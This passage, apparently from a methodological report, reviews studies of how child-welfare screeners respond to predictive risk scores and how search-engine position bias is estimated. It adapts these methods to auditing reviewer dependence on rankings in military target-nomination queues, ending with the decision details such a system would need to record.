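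The original version used two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home, and the other whether someone would report the child again. Each model scored every child in the referral, and staff saw the highest of these scores. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, staff investigated by default and needed a supervisor's approval to do otherwise. Staff could also look up the family's history in county records.

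The rules have since changed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that staff see the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number when the score is 18–20 and the household includes a child under 16. The software then defaults to an investigation, though supervisors regularly override this default. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

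### A fault in the displayed score

After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros in place of a family's real history, so staff saw scores calculated from incomplete data. The county later calculated what the scores should have been, so researchers had two scores for each referral and could check which one the decisions followed.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017 in which staff could choose whether to investigate. Their decisions tracked the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11–15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of the referrals that the software marked for investigation by default, but only 57% of those whose correct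 score would not have triggered the default.

De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. The county cites the study as evidence that its staff do not rely on the tool too much. The results show that staff did not simply obey the displayed score, but staff could still have depended on it considerably, as these invented investigation rates show.

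| | Low score displayed | High score displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score is low | 30% | 45% |
| Correct score is high | 55% | 70% |

Staff in this example follow a high score 70% of the time when it is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. Their decisions depend more on the correct score (a difference of 25 percentage points) than on the displayed one. But displaying a high score instead of a low one still makes an investigation 15 points more likely, whatever the family's real risk.

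An auditor can find out whether staff use other information by comparing referrals with the same displayed score. To measure the rank effect, the auditor has to compare referrals with the same correct score but different displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for referrals that should have triggered the default. Staff investigated them at about the same rate regardless of the displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the errors were random, this would be strong evidence that the displayed score had little effect on these cases.

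### Testing whether the errors were random

In a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) tried to predict the size of each error from the referral's other data. Two standard machine-learning methods did substantially better than guessing, so the errors were not completely random.

The decisions support the same conclusion. The follow-up compared referrals with similar correct scores, adjusting for the month, the type of allegation and the staff member. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher than when it was right. A low score is unlikely to have made staff more worried, so these families probably gave them other reasons for concern. Once investigated, these families also had almost three times the odds of receiving services or having an old case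 reopened.

The way the fault worked may explain this. It replaced a family's history with zeros, which changed nothing for families with no history. The families whose scores were too low would then tend to be those with long records, which staff could still look up.

This kind of confounding can hide a real effect of the score. Suppose a falsely low score makes an investigation 10 percentage points less likely, but the families affected have files that make it 15 points more likely. The auditor would see investigations rise by 5 points and might conclude that staff had recognized the error.

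Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the software fault. If they had, the auditor could in principle measure the confounding by running the faulty software on referrals from before August 2016, when staff saw no scores. Any difference in decisions between referrals it scored too low and those it scored correctly would have to come from the families, and the auditor could subtract it.

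Another weakness of the recalculated scores is that some differed from the displayed scores only because the county's information had changed, for example about which adult was the alleged perpetrator. If an investigation turned up that information, the recalculated score would partly reflect the decision to investigate, and staff would seem better at spotting errors than they were. The researchers expected these changes to matter less than the false zeros.

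### Wrong scores and missing defaults

The follow-up's counts show how common the errors were in its sample of 10,946 referrals.

| Displayed score | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of whom helped build the tool, write in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2023) that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals. That description fits large errors better than errors in general, since Fogliato and colleagues report that only 10% of cases were off by more than five points.

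The default to investigate was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it, and appeared wrongly on only 41 others. If the 2020 sample had a similar number of wrong defaults, the 57% adherence rate for them has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the difference from the overall rate of 66% could easily be chance.

The follow-up also found a hint that staff depended on the default. Referrals with a wrongly displayed default had about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation compared with referrals that had similar correct scores. The p-value was 0.02, above the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01. This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because staff can follow a wrong default less often than a right one and still investigate more often than they would have without it.

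Staff changed their behavior when the tool arrived. Among referrals whose correct score was high enough for the default, the share investigated rose from 65% to 77%, while among the others it fell from 61% to 49%. The rise is hard to explain if the default was missing from most of the first group and staff were ignoring wrong scores. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these referrals still had fairly high displayed scores, and that the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history generally. It is also possible that the displayed score did influence staff and the non-random errors hid its effect.

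### A score available only in the morning

Because of another technical limitation, teams in a large county in the western United States could see a risk score if they met to screen referrals in the morning, but not if they met in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study the effect of the tool, which the county introduced in December 2021.

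Different people call at different times of day, so morning and afternoon teams received different kinds of referrals, even though the time itself has no obvious bearing on a child's safety. Afternoon teams saw more very-low-risk referrals, for example, and more that involved parental substance abuse. After the tool was introduced, morning teams chose to investigate 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%. The researchers could not reliably subtract the gap that existed before the tool, because the older data did not reliably record which session had handled each referral. They adjusted for supervisors, dates and case characteristics instead.

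They estimate that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals, had no clear effect on higher-risk ones, and mattered less over time. Given the 11-point gap between sessions and the missing records, these estimates are suggestive at best.

### The Northampton trial

Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania, avoided the problem by withholding scores at random. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw either the usual records alone or those records plus a risk score.

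Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. Baron said in StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* that the score nudges supervisors to pay particular attention to a family but does not prescribe what to do.

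Because the score was assigned at random, differences between the two groups show what access to it caused. This is not the same as the effect of a higher score. If S_i is the score the model gives to case i, the effect of access is the average of

Y_i(S_i) − Y_i(no score),

while the effect of a higher score is the average of

Y_i(s′) − Y_i(s),

where s′ is higher than s. Two invented agencies show how far apart these can be. Half of the files in each have high scores and half have low ones.

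| Approval rate | Score hidden | Score shown | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A, high scores | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Agency A, low scores | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Agency B, high scores | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| Agency B, low scores | 40% | 45% | +5 points |

In agency A, access to the score has no effect on average, although reviewers respond strongly to the score. In agency B, the average effect is 5 points, but a high score has no more effect than a low one, perhaps because seeing any number makes reviewers more willing to act.

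Grimon and Mills ran a similar trial in Larimer County, Colorado, reported in *Better Together?* (2025). According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, giving staff access to a score reduced hospitalizations for child injuries and let staff concentrate on other important aspects of the allegations. A score may therefore change decisions by freeing people's attention, even if they don't follow it.

Withholding scores lets an audit separate reviewers' independent agreement with the machine from the effect of seeing its score. Reviewers can't follow a score they haven't seen, so the 20-point gap between high- and low-scored files in the hidden column can only come from agreement. In agency A, the gap grows to 50 points when reviewers see the score, so showing it adds 30 points.

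Those 30 points still don't measure exactly what would happen if the same file had a different score, because a different score might affect high- and low-scored files differently. Choosing at random between two scores for each file, as in the college admissions experiment, measures the effect of the score directly.

Hiding the score works only if reviewers can't infer it. In a target queue sorted by score, a nomination's position would reveal its score, so the organization would also have to change the display order. Reviewers who see scores on some files may learn which features raise the score and apply that knowledge to the other files, in which case the audit would underestimate the effect of showing scores.

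Withholding a useful score also has risks. In Northampton, the children whose supervisors didn't see the score later had more reports of maltreatment. But withholding a score is easier to justify than deliberately displaying a wrong one, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say would be unethical in child protection. Reviewers without a score at least know they have to judge the file on their own.

### What caseworkers said about the scores

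Trials show whether risk scores changed decisions, but not how people interpreted the scores. In Douglas County, Colorado, officials randomly assigned which teams of caseworkers could see a risk score and let researchers record the teams' meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts covering 207 referrals, some with scores.

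The teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral. They reviewed the family's history and the new report, and discussed whether to investigate. Teams with access to the score, which ran from 1 to 20, opened it only after this first discussion and were supposed to consider it in the final decision.

Caseworkers focused on very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described middling scores as "useless". This may have been reasonable, since the predicted risk changed only moderately in the middle of the range. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of being removed from home within two years, compared with 35% for those with a score of 20.

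The caseworkers accepted a score without question when it agreed with their view, but usually looked for reasons the tool might be wrong when it didn't. For instance, they decided against investigating one referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them. Such explanations could be sound, since the tool did not use the new report.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team had planned not to investigate and then reconsidered.

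This procedure comes unusually close to revealing both potential outcomes for the same case, because the team reaches a view without the score and then decides again with it. But people who have just argued for a decision in front of colleagues may be reluctant to change it, so caseworkers might have followed the score more often if they had seen it first. The team also knew that researchers were recording them.

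### Why a straight line misses the pattern

Eiermann and colleagues also fitted a model in which each extra point of score changes the log-odds of an investigation by the same amount. They estimated a change of −0.02 per point (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), which they took to confirm that scores rarely changed decisions.

The transcripts are better evidence for that than the model. The model's 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.06 per point, so going from a score of 1 to 20 could cut the odds of an investigation by more than 80% or triple them. The model also measures only association, not the effect of the score.

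A straight line would be the wrong shape even with far more data and randomly assigned scores. Suppose that displaying a score of 18–20 raises approvals by 12 points, a score of 1–3 lowers them by 12, and a score of 4–17 has no effect. If all 20 scores are equally common, the best-fitting line rises by 0.92 points per unit of score, even across the range where the score has no effect.

| Change in displayed score | True effect | Straight-line estimate |
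|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 | 0 points | 4.6 points |
| 17 to 18 | 12 points | 0.9 points |
| 3 to 18 | 24 points | 13.8 points |

An auditor using the line would report dependence in the middle of the range, where there is none, and badly underestimate it near the top. If the outcome were reading time and reviewers spent two extra minutes on files at both extremes, the line would be flat and the auditor would find no dependence.

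Estimating the effect separately for low, middling and high scores is safer, provided the bands are chosen before anyone looks at the results. Suppose a target audit has as many nominations as the Northampton trial had cases, shows scores for half of them, and finds approval rates of about 50%. If reviewers respond only to scores of 18–20, and those raise approvals by 12 percentage points, showing scores raises approvals by only 1.8 points on average. The margin of error is about 2.8 points, so the audit would probably find no overall effect. Among the roughly 710 nominations scored 18–20, the margin is about 7 points, so a 12-point effect would usually be clear.

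## Position effects estimated from arXiv and Google Drive search logs

Most organizations that rank things replace their ranker from time to time, whereas faulty scores are rare accidents and few organizations withhold scores at random. Search engines change their rankers constantly, and researchers use these changes to measure how position affects clicks. The effect matters because companies train rankers on past clicks. People click more on results near the top, so a ranker trained on raw clicks partly reproduces the old order, whether or not that order was good.

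### Two explanations for the same clicks

Most of this research starts from the *position-based model*:

P(click) = p_k × r.

Here p_k is the *propensity*, the probability that a user examines the result at position k, and r is the result's relevance, the probability that the user clicks on it after examining it. In this model, propensity depends only on the position, and relevance depends only on the result and the search. The model is a special case of the earlier equation for opening and approving a file, in which rank does not affect whether someone approves a file after opening it.

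Clicks alone cannot separate the effect of a result's position from the effect of its relevance. If people click on 40% of the results in first place and 20% of those in fifth, the difference could equally well arise because the first-place results are more relevant or because people are more likely to look at them.

| Explanation | Propensity, 1st and 5th | Relevance, 1st and 5th | Click rate, 1st and 5th |
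|---|---|---|---|
| Only position matters | 100%, 50% | 40%, 40% | 40%, 20% |
| Only relevance matters | 100%, 100% | 40%, 20% | 40%, 20% |

Any mixture of the two would also fit. More clicks from the same ranker would not help if that ranker always put the same results in the same places.

### Swapping two results

A small experiment resolves the ambiguity. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, describe a version in which the search engine swaps the first result with the one at position k in a random share of searches. The researchers then follow the results that the ranker wanted to put first. Some stayed there and others moved to position k, but chance decided which, so both groups have the same average relevance, r̄:

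click rate of results left first = p_1 × r̄

click rate of results moved to k = p_k × r̄.

Dividing the second line by the first cancels r̄ and leaves p_k/p_1. If people click on 30% of the results left in first place and 12% of those moved to fifth, p_5/p_1 is 0.4.

The experiment gives only the ratio of p_5 to p_1, not the two values separately. That is enough to train a ranker, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change what the ranker learns. An auditor should also report the two rates, since a ratio of 0.4 could mean a drop from 30% to 12% or from 5% to 2%.

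Even small swaps can annoy users. In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) measured how reordering results affected an email search and a file search at Google. They used the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the position of the clicked result, which falls when people have to look further down. Shuffling the top five file results lowered it by 31%, and shuffling the top three email results by 14%. Swapping only the top two lowered it by 12% for files and 7% for emails, while swapping neighboring results further down had no clear effect.

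Researchers can therefore limit the damage by swapping only neighbors and multiplying the ratios:

p_3/p_1 = (p_2/p_1) × (p_3/p_2).

But they still need the disruptive swap of the top two results to compare any other position with first place. Likewise, a targeting organization that refused to move its top nominations could not use swaps to learn how being at the top affects a nomination.

### Swaps that have already happened

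Agarwal and colleagues' main idea is that a search engine with more than one ranker has already run many such experiments. Suppose one ranker would put a document second for a particular search and another would put it sixth. If the search is assigned to one of these rankers at random, whether the document appears second or sixth is also random. *Intervention harvesting* means using these differences between rankers as if they were swaps.

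For each pair of positions, the researchers collect every combination of search and document that one ranker would put at one position and another ranker would put at the other. Each search only has to happen once, because the log records whether the user clicked the document at the position where it was shown. The researchers can find where the other ranker would have put it by rerunning the old ranker, if the company has kept a working copy and the data it used.

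The method requires that searches not depend on the ranker. Assigning rankers at random, as in the admissions experiment, guarantees this. If a company replaced one ranker with another, the condition holds only if people searched for similar things before and after the change. The condition could easily fail for targets. If an organization introduced a new ranker just as a campaign moved from air defenses to vehicles, the two rankers would have handled different nominations, and any difference in approvals might come from the nominations rather than the rankers.

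Even with random assignment, one ranker may handle more searches than another. The researchers correct for this with a weight for each document and position:

w = number of searches handled by the rankers that put the document at that position.

They then divide each click by its weight and add up the results at each of the two positions. On average, the totals are p_k × R and p_k′ × R, where R is the total relevance of the documents in the set. R cancels when one total is divided by the other, which leaves p_k/p_k′.

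A worked example shows why the weights matter. Suppose 1,000 target queues each contain one strong nomination and one weak one. When reviewers read them, they approve the strong nomination 80% of the time and the weak one 40% of the time. Ranker A orders 750 queues chosen at random, with the strong nomination at rank 2 and the weak one at rank 6. Ranker B orders the other 250 and reverses the two. Reviewers read every nomination at rank 2 but only 75% of those at rank 6, so the true p_6/p_2 is 0.75.

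| | Approvals under A (750 queues) | Approvals under B (250 queues) | Raw approval rate | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 2 | 600 (strong) | 100 (weak) | 0.70 | 600/750 + 100/250 = 1.2 |
| Rank 6 | 225 (weak) | 150 (strong) | 0.375 | 225/750 + 150/250 = 0.9 |

The ratio of the raw rates is 0.375/0.70, or about 0.54, which greatly exaggerates the effect of rank. Most nominations at rank 2 are weak, because the ranker that puts weak ones there ran three times as often as the other. The weighted sums count strong and weak nominations equally at both ranks and give the correct ratio, 0.9/1.2 = 0.75.

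An auditor can use the weights without accepting the position-based model. Dividing each sum by the number of nominations (two) gives average approval rates of 60% at rank 2 and 45% at rank 6. The difference of 15 percentage points is the rank effect for the nominations that the rankers placed differently. This calculation needs no theory of why reviewers approve, but it does assume that the nominations do not depend on the ranker and that changes elsewhere in the queue do not affect approval.

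### Combining every pair of positions

Ten positions form 45 pairs, some of which have little data. An auditor could estimate p_10/p_1 from only the documents that moved between first and tenth place, or by multiplying the nine ratios between neighboring positions, but either method leaves most of the log unused.

Agarwal and colleagues' *AllPairs* estimator uses all the pairs at once. It gives each position a single propensity, p_k, and each pair of positions a single average relevance, r_kk′. It then finds the values that best predict the weighted clicks, by maximizing the sum over all pairs of

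C × log(p_k × r_kk′) + N × log(1 − p_k × r_kk′).

C is the weighted total of clicks at position k on documents from that pair's set, and N is the same total for non-clicks. Each pair contributes two such terms, one for each of its positions. The researchers keep the propensities and discard the relevances. They never have to estimate an individual document's relevance.

In simulations with known propensities, multiplying the ratios between neighboring positions took at least ten times as much data as AllPairs to reach the same accuracy. AllPairs also stayed accurate when one ranker had handled most of the searches. It was least accurate when the two rankers were nearly identical, because few documents changed position. Its accuracy also fell somewhat when the rankers were very different, because many documents dropped out of the top ten for one of them.

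### Results from arXiv and Google Drive

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the full-text search of arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, and on the search box of Google Drive, an online file storage service. On arXiv, they randomly assigned each search to one of three rankers. In about half of the searches, they then swapped the first result with a lower one, which gave them an experimental benchmark from the same weeks. The Google Drive data came from a test that randomly gave users either the existing ranker or a new one.

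| | arXiv | Google Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | about 53,000, half for the benchmark | 877,689 |
| Positions studied | 21 | 5 |
| Results that the rankers placed differently | about 93% | about 6% |
| Items that moved between 1st and 2nd | 13,625 | 19,516 |
| Items that moved between 1st and 5th | 5,231 | 244 |

On arXiv, most of the harvested propensities fell within the benchmark's 95% confidence intervals, and their own intervals were much narrower. Harvesting is more efficient because one search can supply data on many pairs of positions, while a deliberate swap supplies data on only one pair.

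Google Drive was a harder test because its two rankers were very similar. They returned the same top five for three quarters of the searches, and most documents that moved shifted by only one place. The estimate for fifth place therefore depends largely on chains of small moves. The estimate was still close to the benchmark, while raw click rates were far off. This benchmark is weaker than the one for arXiv because it came from a different time and ranker, and Agarwal and colleagues had to assume that users' habits had not changed.

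These results are good evidence that differences between rankers can replace deliberate swaps, but they are not evidence that p_k measures whether people look at a result. If people looked at every result but trusted lower ones less, a result swapped into a lower position would still get fewer clicks, and the benchmark and the harvested estimate would still agree.

A single curve can also hide differences between kinds of search. In *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation*, Fang, Agarwal and Joachims (2019) extended the arXiv experiment to 138,600 searches and found clearly different position curves for searches with operators such as AND and OR and searches without them. They suggest that people who use operators are often looking up something specific and rewrite the search if the first few results don't match, while the others are exploring and go further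 down the list. Reviewers on a quiet night shift and reviewers in the first hours of a war could differ at least as much, so an auditor should not assume that one curve fits both.

### Logs from a single ranker

Many organizations have used only one ranker or have lost the old ones. Wang and colleagues estimate propensities from ordinary logs with *expectation maximization*, which alternates between guessing the values missing from the log and updating the model to fit those guesses.

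Suppose the current guess for some position is a propensity of 0.5, and every result there has a relevance of 0.4. A click means that the user examined the result and found it relevant. If there was no click, the probability that the user examined it anyway is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375.

In the same way, the probability that an unclicked result was relevant is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.25. The next step treats these probabilities as data. If 300 of 1,000 results at the position got clicks, the new propensity is (300 + 700 × 0.375) / 1,000, or about 0.56. The procedure also updates the relevance estimates, then repeats both steps until the estimates converge, which took about ten rounds on the email data.

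The standard procedure requires the same document to appear at several positions for the same search. That rarely happens with private email, so Wang and colleagues instead train a model to predict relevance from the features that the ranker uses. Documents with similar features can then substitute for a single document shown at different positions.

This method has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that its estimates came much closer than raw click rates to the results of randomized swaps. But when Agarwal and colleagues applied it to their Google Drive data, the estimates were far from the benchmark. Errors in the relevance model can carry over into the propensities. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018), Ai, Bi and colleagues train the ranker and the propensities together, which is more convenient but has the same weakness. *Ranker-agnostic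 Contextual Position Bias Estimation* (2021) offers a version for logs whose rankers are unknown. For a target queue, all of these methods amount to adjusting for an imperfect measure of merit, which removed only about a quarter of the false gap in the first invented queue.

Aslanyan and Porwal (2019), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, avoid modeling relevance by following items that moved on their own. On the shopping site eBay, an item's position for the same search shifts as its popularity changes and other items sell. They collected about 40,000 cases from web searches in which an item appeared at two positions and got a click at only one of them. If the positions are a and b, then

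P(click only at a) = p_a r × (1 − p_b r)

P(click only at b) = p_b r × (1 − p_a r).

When clicks are rare, both brackets are close to 1 and r cancels out. The probability that the click came at position a is then p_a / (p_a + p_b). If 1,000 items each appeared both 5th and 50th and were clicked once, and 800 of those clicks came when the item was 5th, then p_50/p_5 is 200/800, or 0.25. Aslanyan and Porwal chose the propensities that best fit all the cases together, which let them estimate the curve down to the 500th place.

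The method requires that an item's appeal not change along with its position, so the eBay study compared only appearances on the same day at the same price and left out auctions. The study had no randomized benchmark, but the method recovered the true curve in simulations, and some of the eBay results are easy to interpret. For example, on phones, where results load 40 at a time, attention dipped toward the end of each batch and recovered when the next one loaded.

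The method would need changes before anyone used it on approvals. Approvals may be common, and the method would then misestimate the effect of rank because it counts only nominations approved at one rank and not the other. Suppose reviewers approve a nomination 90% of the time at rank 2 and 80% at rank 40. The probability of approval only at rank 2 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and only at rank 40 it is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The method would report a ratio of 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, when the true ratio is 0.89. When most items get several clicks, Aslanyan and Porwal recommend dividing clicks at one position by clicks at the other. This gives the right answer here but needs more data for each pair of ranks.

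The other problem is that approval probably removes a nomination from the queue. Any nomination that appears twice would then have gone unapproved the first time, so any approval would come at the second rank. To avoid this, the organization would need two reviewers to judge the same nomination independently at different ranks.

### When a two-tower model can separate rank from merit

Companies now often estimate position effects with *two-tower models*. One neural network, or tower, estimates relevance from the features of the result, and the other estimates the effect of position. The model adds their outputs to get the log-odds of a click:

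log-odds of a click = θ_k + γ,

where θ_k is the effect of position k and γ is the relevance of the result. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when such a model can recover the two parts.

The model cannot separate the effect of position (θ) from the effect of the result itself (γ) if each result appears at only one position. Adding 1 to θ_6 and subtracting 1 from the γ of every result in sixth place would leave the predicted clicks unchanged. If some of those results also appear in second place, lowering their γ would change the predictions there. A chain of moves must connect all the positions, but not every result has to move, and not every pair of positions needs a direct comparison. In a target queue, two rankers might shuffle nominations within the high and low tiers but never move one between tiers. The auditor could then estimate the effect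 of rank within each tier, but not the effect of being in the high tier.

Hager and colleagues also show that similar results can link positions even if no single result appears at more than one position. This works only if results with similar features appear at different positions and relevance doesn't change abruptly between nearly identical results. Adding features makes close matches harder to find, while using fewer makes the model more likely to leave out something important.

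Hager and colleagues also examine why two-tower models used in industry had ranked worse when trained on logs from better rankers. They prove that the ranker has no effect on the estimates if the model can reproduce people's behavior exactly and there is enough overlap between positions. If the model is wrong and its errors are related to where the ranker puts things, the estimated position effects can include those errors.

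Suppose the ranker and the reviewers both see intercepted messages that are missing from the auditor's data. The ranker puts nominations supported by messages at the top, and reviewers would approve 80% of them at any rank. Nominations that look the same in the auditor's data but have no supporting messages go to the bottom, and reviewers would approve 50% of them at any rank. Because the two groups differ only by rank in the auditor's data, the model estimates a rank effect of 30 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

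In simulations, Hager and colleagues made the model wrong in three ways: they fitted a straight-line model to curved preferences, hid 36 of the 136 features that the ranker used, and had the ranker sort by expert judgments that the features could not fully predict. In each case, the estimated position effects were further from the truth when the ranker's order was less random. This bias comes from systematic sorting, regardless of its quality, since a ranker that deliberately put the worst results first caused just as much.

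They suggest giving more weight to results at positions where the ranker seldom put them. In the simulations, this removed the extra bias from the ranker's order but not the bias caused by the wrong model alone, and it did nothing when the ranker never varied its order. They also advise checking whether the model's prediction errors are related to the ranker's choices. This check is worth doing, but it would find nothing in the example of the intercepted messages, because the false effect of rank fits the approvals perfectly.

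### Reviewers who open every file

Under the position-based model, position affects only whether people look at an item. That is reasonable for a search engine, where most people never reach the bottom of the page. But a reviewer who has to decide on every nomination may open every file, in which case p_k is 1 at every rank and the model predicts no rank effect. If approvals are still less frequent further down the queue, a ratio of 0.75 does not mean that a quarter of the files went unread.

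An auditor can test this by repeating the swap or harvesting analysis, measuring how often reviewers open files instead of how often they approve them. If reviewers open files at rank 6 about as often as at rank 2, but the ratio for approvals is 0.75, the effect must arise after they open the file. If both ratios are 0.75, skipping could account for the whole effect. Reviewers may open a file without reading it, so the auditor should also compare how long they spend on the same nominations at each rank.

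### Trust in high-ranked results

People may also judge a result more favorably because it is near the top. Researchers call this *trust bias*. An early eye-tracking study found that people clicked more on higher results even when they had looked at both and the results were equally relevant on average. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, a separate paper with the same first author as the harvesting study, add this to the position-based model:

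P(click) = θ_k × [g_k × r + b_k × (1 − r)].

Here θ_k is the probability that the user examines position k, and r is the probability that the result is truly relevant. A user who examines a result at position k clicks on it with probability g_k if it is relevant and b_k if it is not. The position-based model assumes that g_k is always 1 and b_k is always 0.

In millions of searches on Gmail and Google Drive, g_k hardly changed with position, but b_k was much higher near the top. People usually clicked a relevant result they had examined, whatever its position, but they were more likely to click an irrelevant result they had examined if it was ranked near the top. A live test on Gmail, with about 100 million searches per version, gives some support to the model. A ranker trained with the trust correction got 0.33% (±0.28%) more clicks than one trained with propensities from randomized swaps.

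The estimates of b_k are less certain because they come from expectation maximization and so depend on a model of relevance. Randomized swaps could not have supplied them, because a swap measures how many clicks a position gets but not how many of those clicks were mistakes. The worked example with rankers A and B has the same limitation, since two very different kinds of review would each produce its weighted sums of 1.2 and 0.9.

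| | Strong approved | Weak approved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 2 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Rank 6, if a quarter of the files go unread | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Rank 6, if reviewers read everything but give weak files less benefit of the doubt | 80% | 10% | 45% |

Both versions give a ratio of 0.75, but the organization is missing good targets at the bottom of the queue in the first and approving bad ones at the top in the second.

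Telling skipping apart from trust requires some nominations of known merit. The organization could plant test files at random ranks, with safeguards so that approving one could never lead to a strike, or use real nominations whose merit an independent investigation later established. The auditor then compares approvals at high and low ranks, separately for good and bad nominations. Skipping lowers approvals of good and bad nominations by the same proportion, while trust mainly affects approvals of bad ones.

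The distinction also matters when correcting old records. If reviewers only skip files, dividing approvals by the propensity at each rank recovers what they would have approved after reading everything. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves that no correction of this kind can remove trust bias. In the formula above, even a nomination with no merit gets approved with probability θ_k × b_k, and dividing by a propensity only rescales these mistaken approvals. A correction for trust bias has to subtract them first, which requires an estimate of how often they happen.

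### Effects that are not proportional

The position-based model also assumes that a low position reduces every item's chances by the same proportion. That holds if reviewers only skip files, but not if they use the rank to settle borderline cases.

An auditor can sometimes tell from the logs alone whether reviewers are leaving files unread or trusting the rank. In the worked example, the auditor can separate the nominations that ranker A placed higher from those that ranker B placed higher, without knowing which are strong. If a quarter of the files at rank 6 go unread, the ratio is 0.75 in both groups. If reviewers trust the rank, it is 1.0 in the group that A placed higher and 0.25 in the other. The test works only if the groups differ in merit, so two equal ratios are weak evidence when the rankers are about equally good. Grouping nominations by an independent grade or by type of target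 can sharpen the contrast.

Another check compares ratios that should agree. If the effect is proportional, p_4/p_2 times p_6/p_4 should equal p_6/p_2 measured directly, even though different nominations contribute to each ratio. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying the ratios from neighbor swaps matched a full shuffle of the top results very well. This supports the model, but the trust-bias study later found clear signs of misplaced trust in similar Google services, so the check can evidently miss misplaced trust.

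If the effect isn't proportional, a harvested ratio may describe only the nominations that the rankers disagree about. In the admissions experiment, those were mostly applicants with middling scores. Suppose moving a nomination from rank 2 to rank 6 cuts approval of borderline cases from 60% to 30% and leaves clear cases at 90%. If 80% of the nominations that the rankers place differently are borderline, the approval rate for all the nominations placed differently falls from 66% to 42%, a ratio of 0.64. If only 20% of the whole queue is borderline, the same move would cut the overall rate from 84% to 78%, a ratio of 0.93. An auditor who applied 0.64 to the whole queue would expect a fall of about 30 percentage points instead of 6. It is safer to report the effect in percentage points for borderline and clear cases separately, along with each group's share of the queue.

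## What a targeting organization would have to record

An auditor can compare rankers, tiers or reading orders only if the software stored the right details when the reviewer decided. Some gaps can be filled later, as when Albright rebuilt Kentucky's risk totals from checklist answers. Others are permanent. For example, nobody could reproduce the fault in Allegheny's software.

### The fields

| Record | What an auditor cannot do without it |
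|---|---|
| Rank and display order at the moment of review | Tell the machine's ranking from the order in which the reviewer worked |
| Raw score, unrounded | Compare near-ties on either side of a tier boundary |
| Tier cutoffs, with the label and default action at each | Work out which change at a boundary affected approvals |
| Ranker version, with a working copy and its inputs | Find where another ranker would have put the same nomination |
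| Nominations nobody opened | Separate skipping from rejection |
| Times of opening and decision | Detect fatigue, or files that reviewers opened but barely read |
| Reviewer | Separate the effect of rank from differences between people |
| Manual reordering | Separate a commander's choices from the machine's |
| Evidence as it then stood | Have someone else judge the same file |
| Rejections and stated reasons | Calculate an approval rate, or learn what reviewers objected to |

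Records of rejections are probably the easiest to lose, because an organization has more practical reasons to keep the file on a target it strikes than on one it turns down. Nominations also leave a queue without a decision when they expire or a filter hides them. The log should therefore distinguish nominations that the reviewer never saw, saw but did not open, opened without deciding, passed to someone else, rejected, or approved. If several people handle a nomination, from the analyst who checks the label to the commander who orders the strike, the log should record each person's decision.

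The log would have to keep the rank the software first gave each nomination, because manual reordering can create a false rank effect even in a randomized audit. Suppose software shuffles 1,000 nominations, and reviewers would approve 60% of them at any rank. A commander then moves 50 targets that reviewers are sure to approve from the bottom half to the top. Approval is now about 64% among the 550 nominations at the top and 56% among the other 450. Grouping the nominations by their original ranks restores 60% in both halves.

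The log has to include a copy of the evidence as it was when the reviewer saw it. Some of Allegheny's recalculated scores used information that arrived after the decision, and a saved link to a live map would have the same problem. If a language model summarized the intelligence, the log has to include the exact text the reviewer saw, because the model may word it differently the next time.

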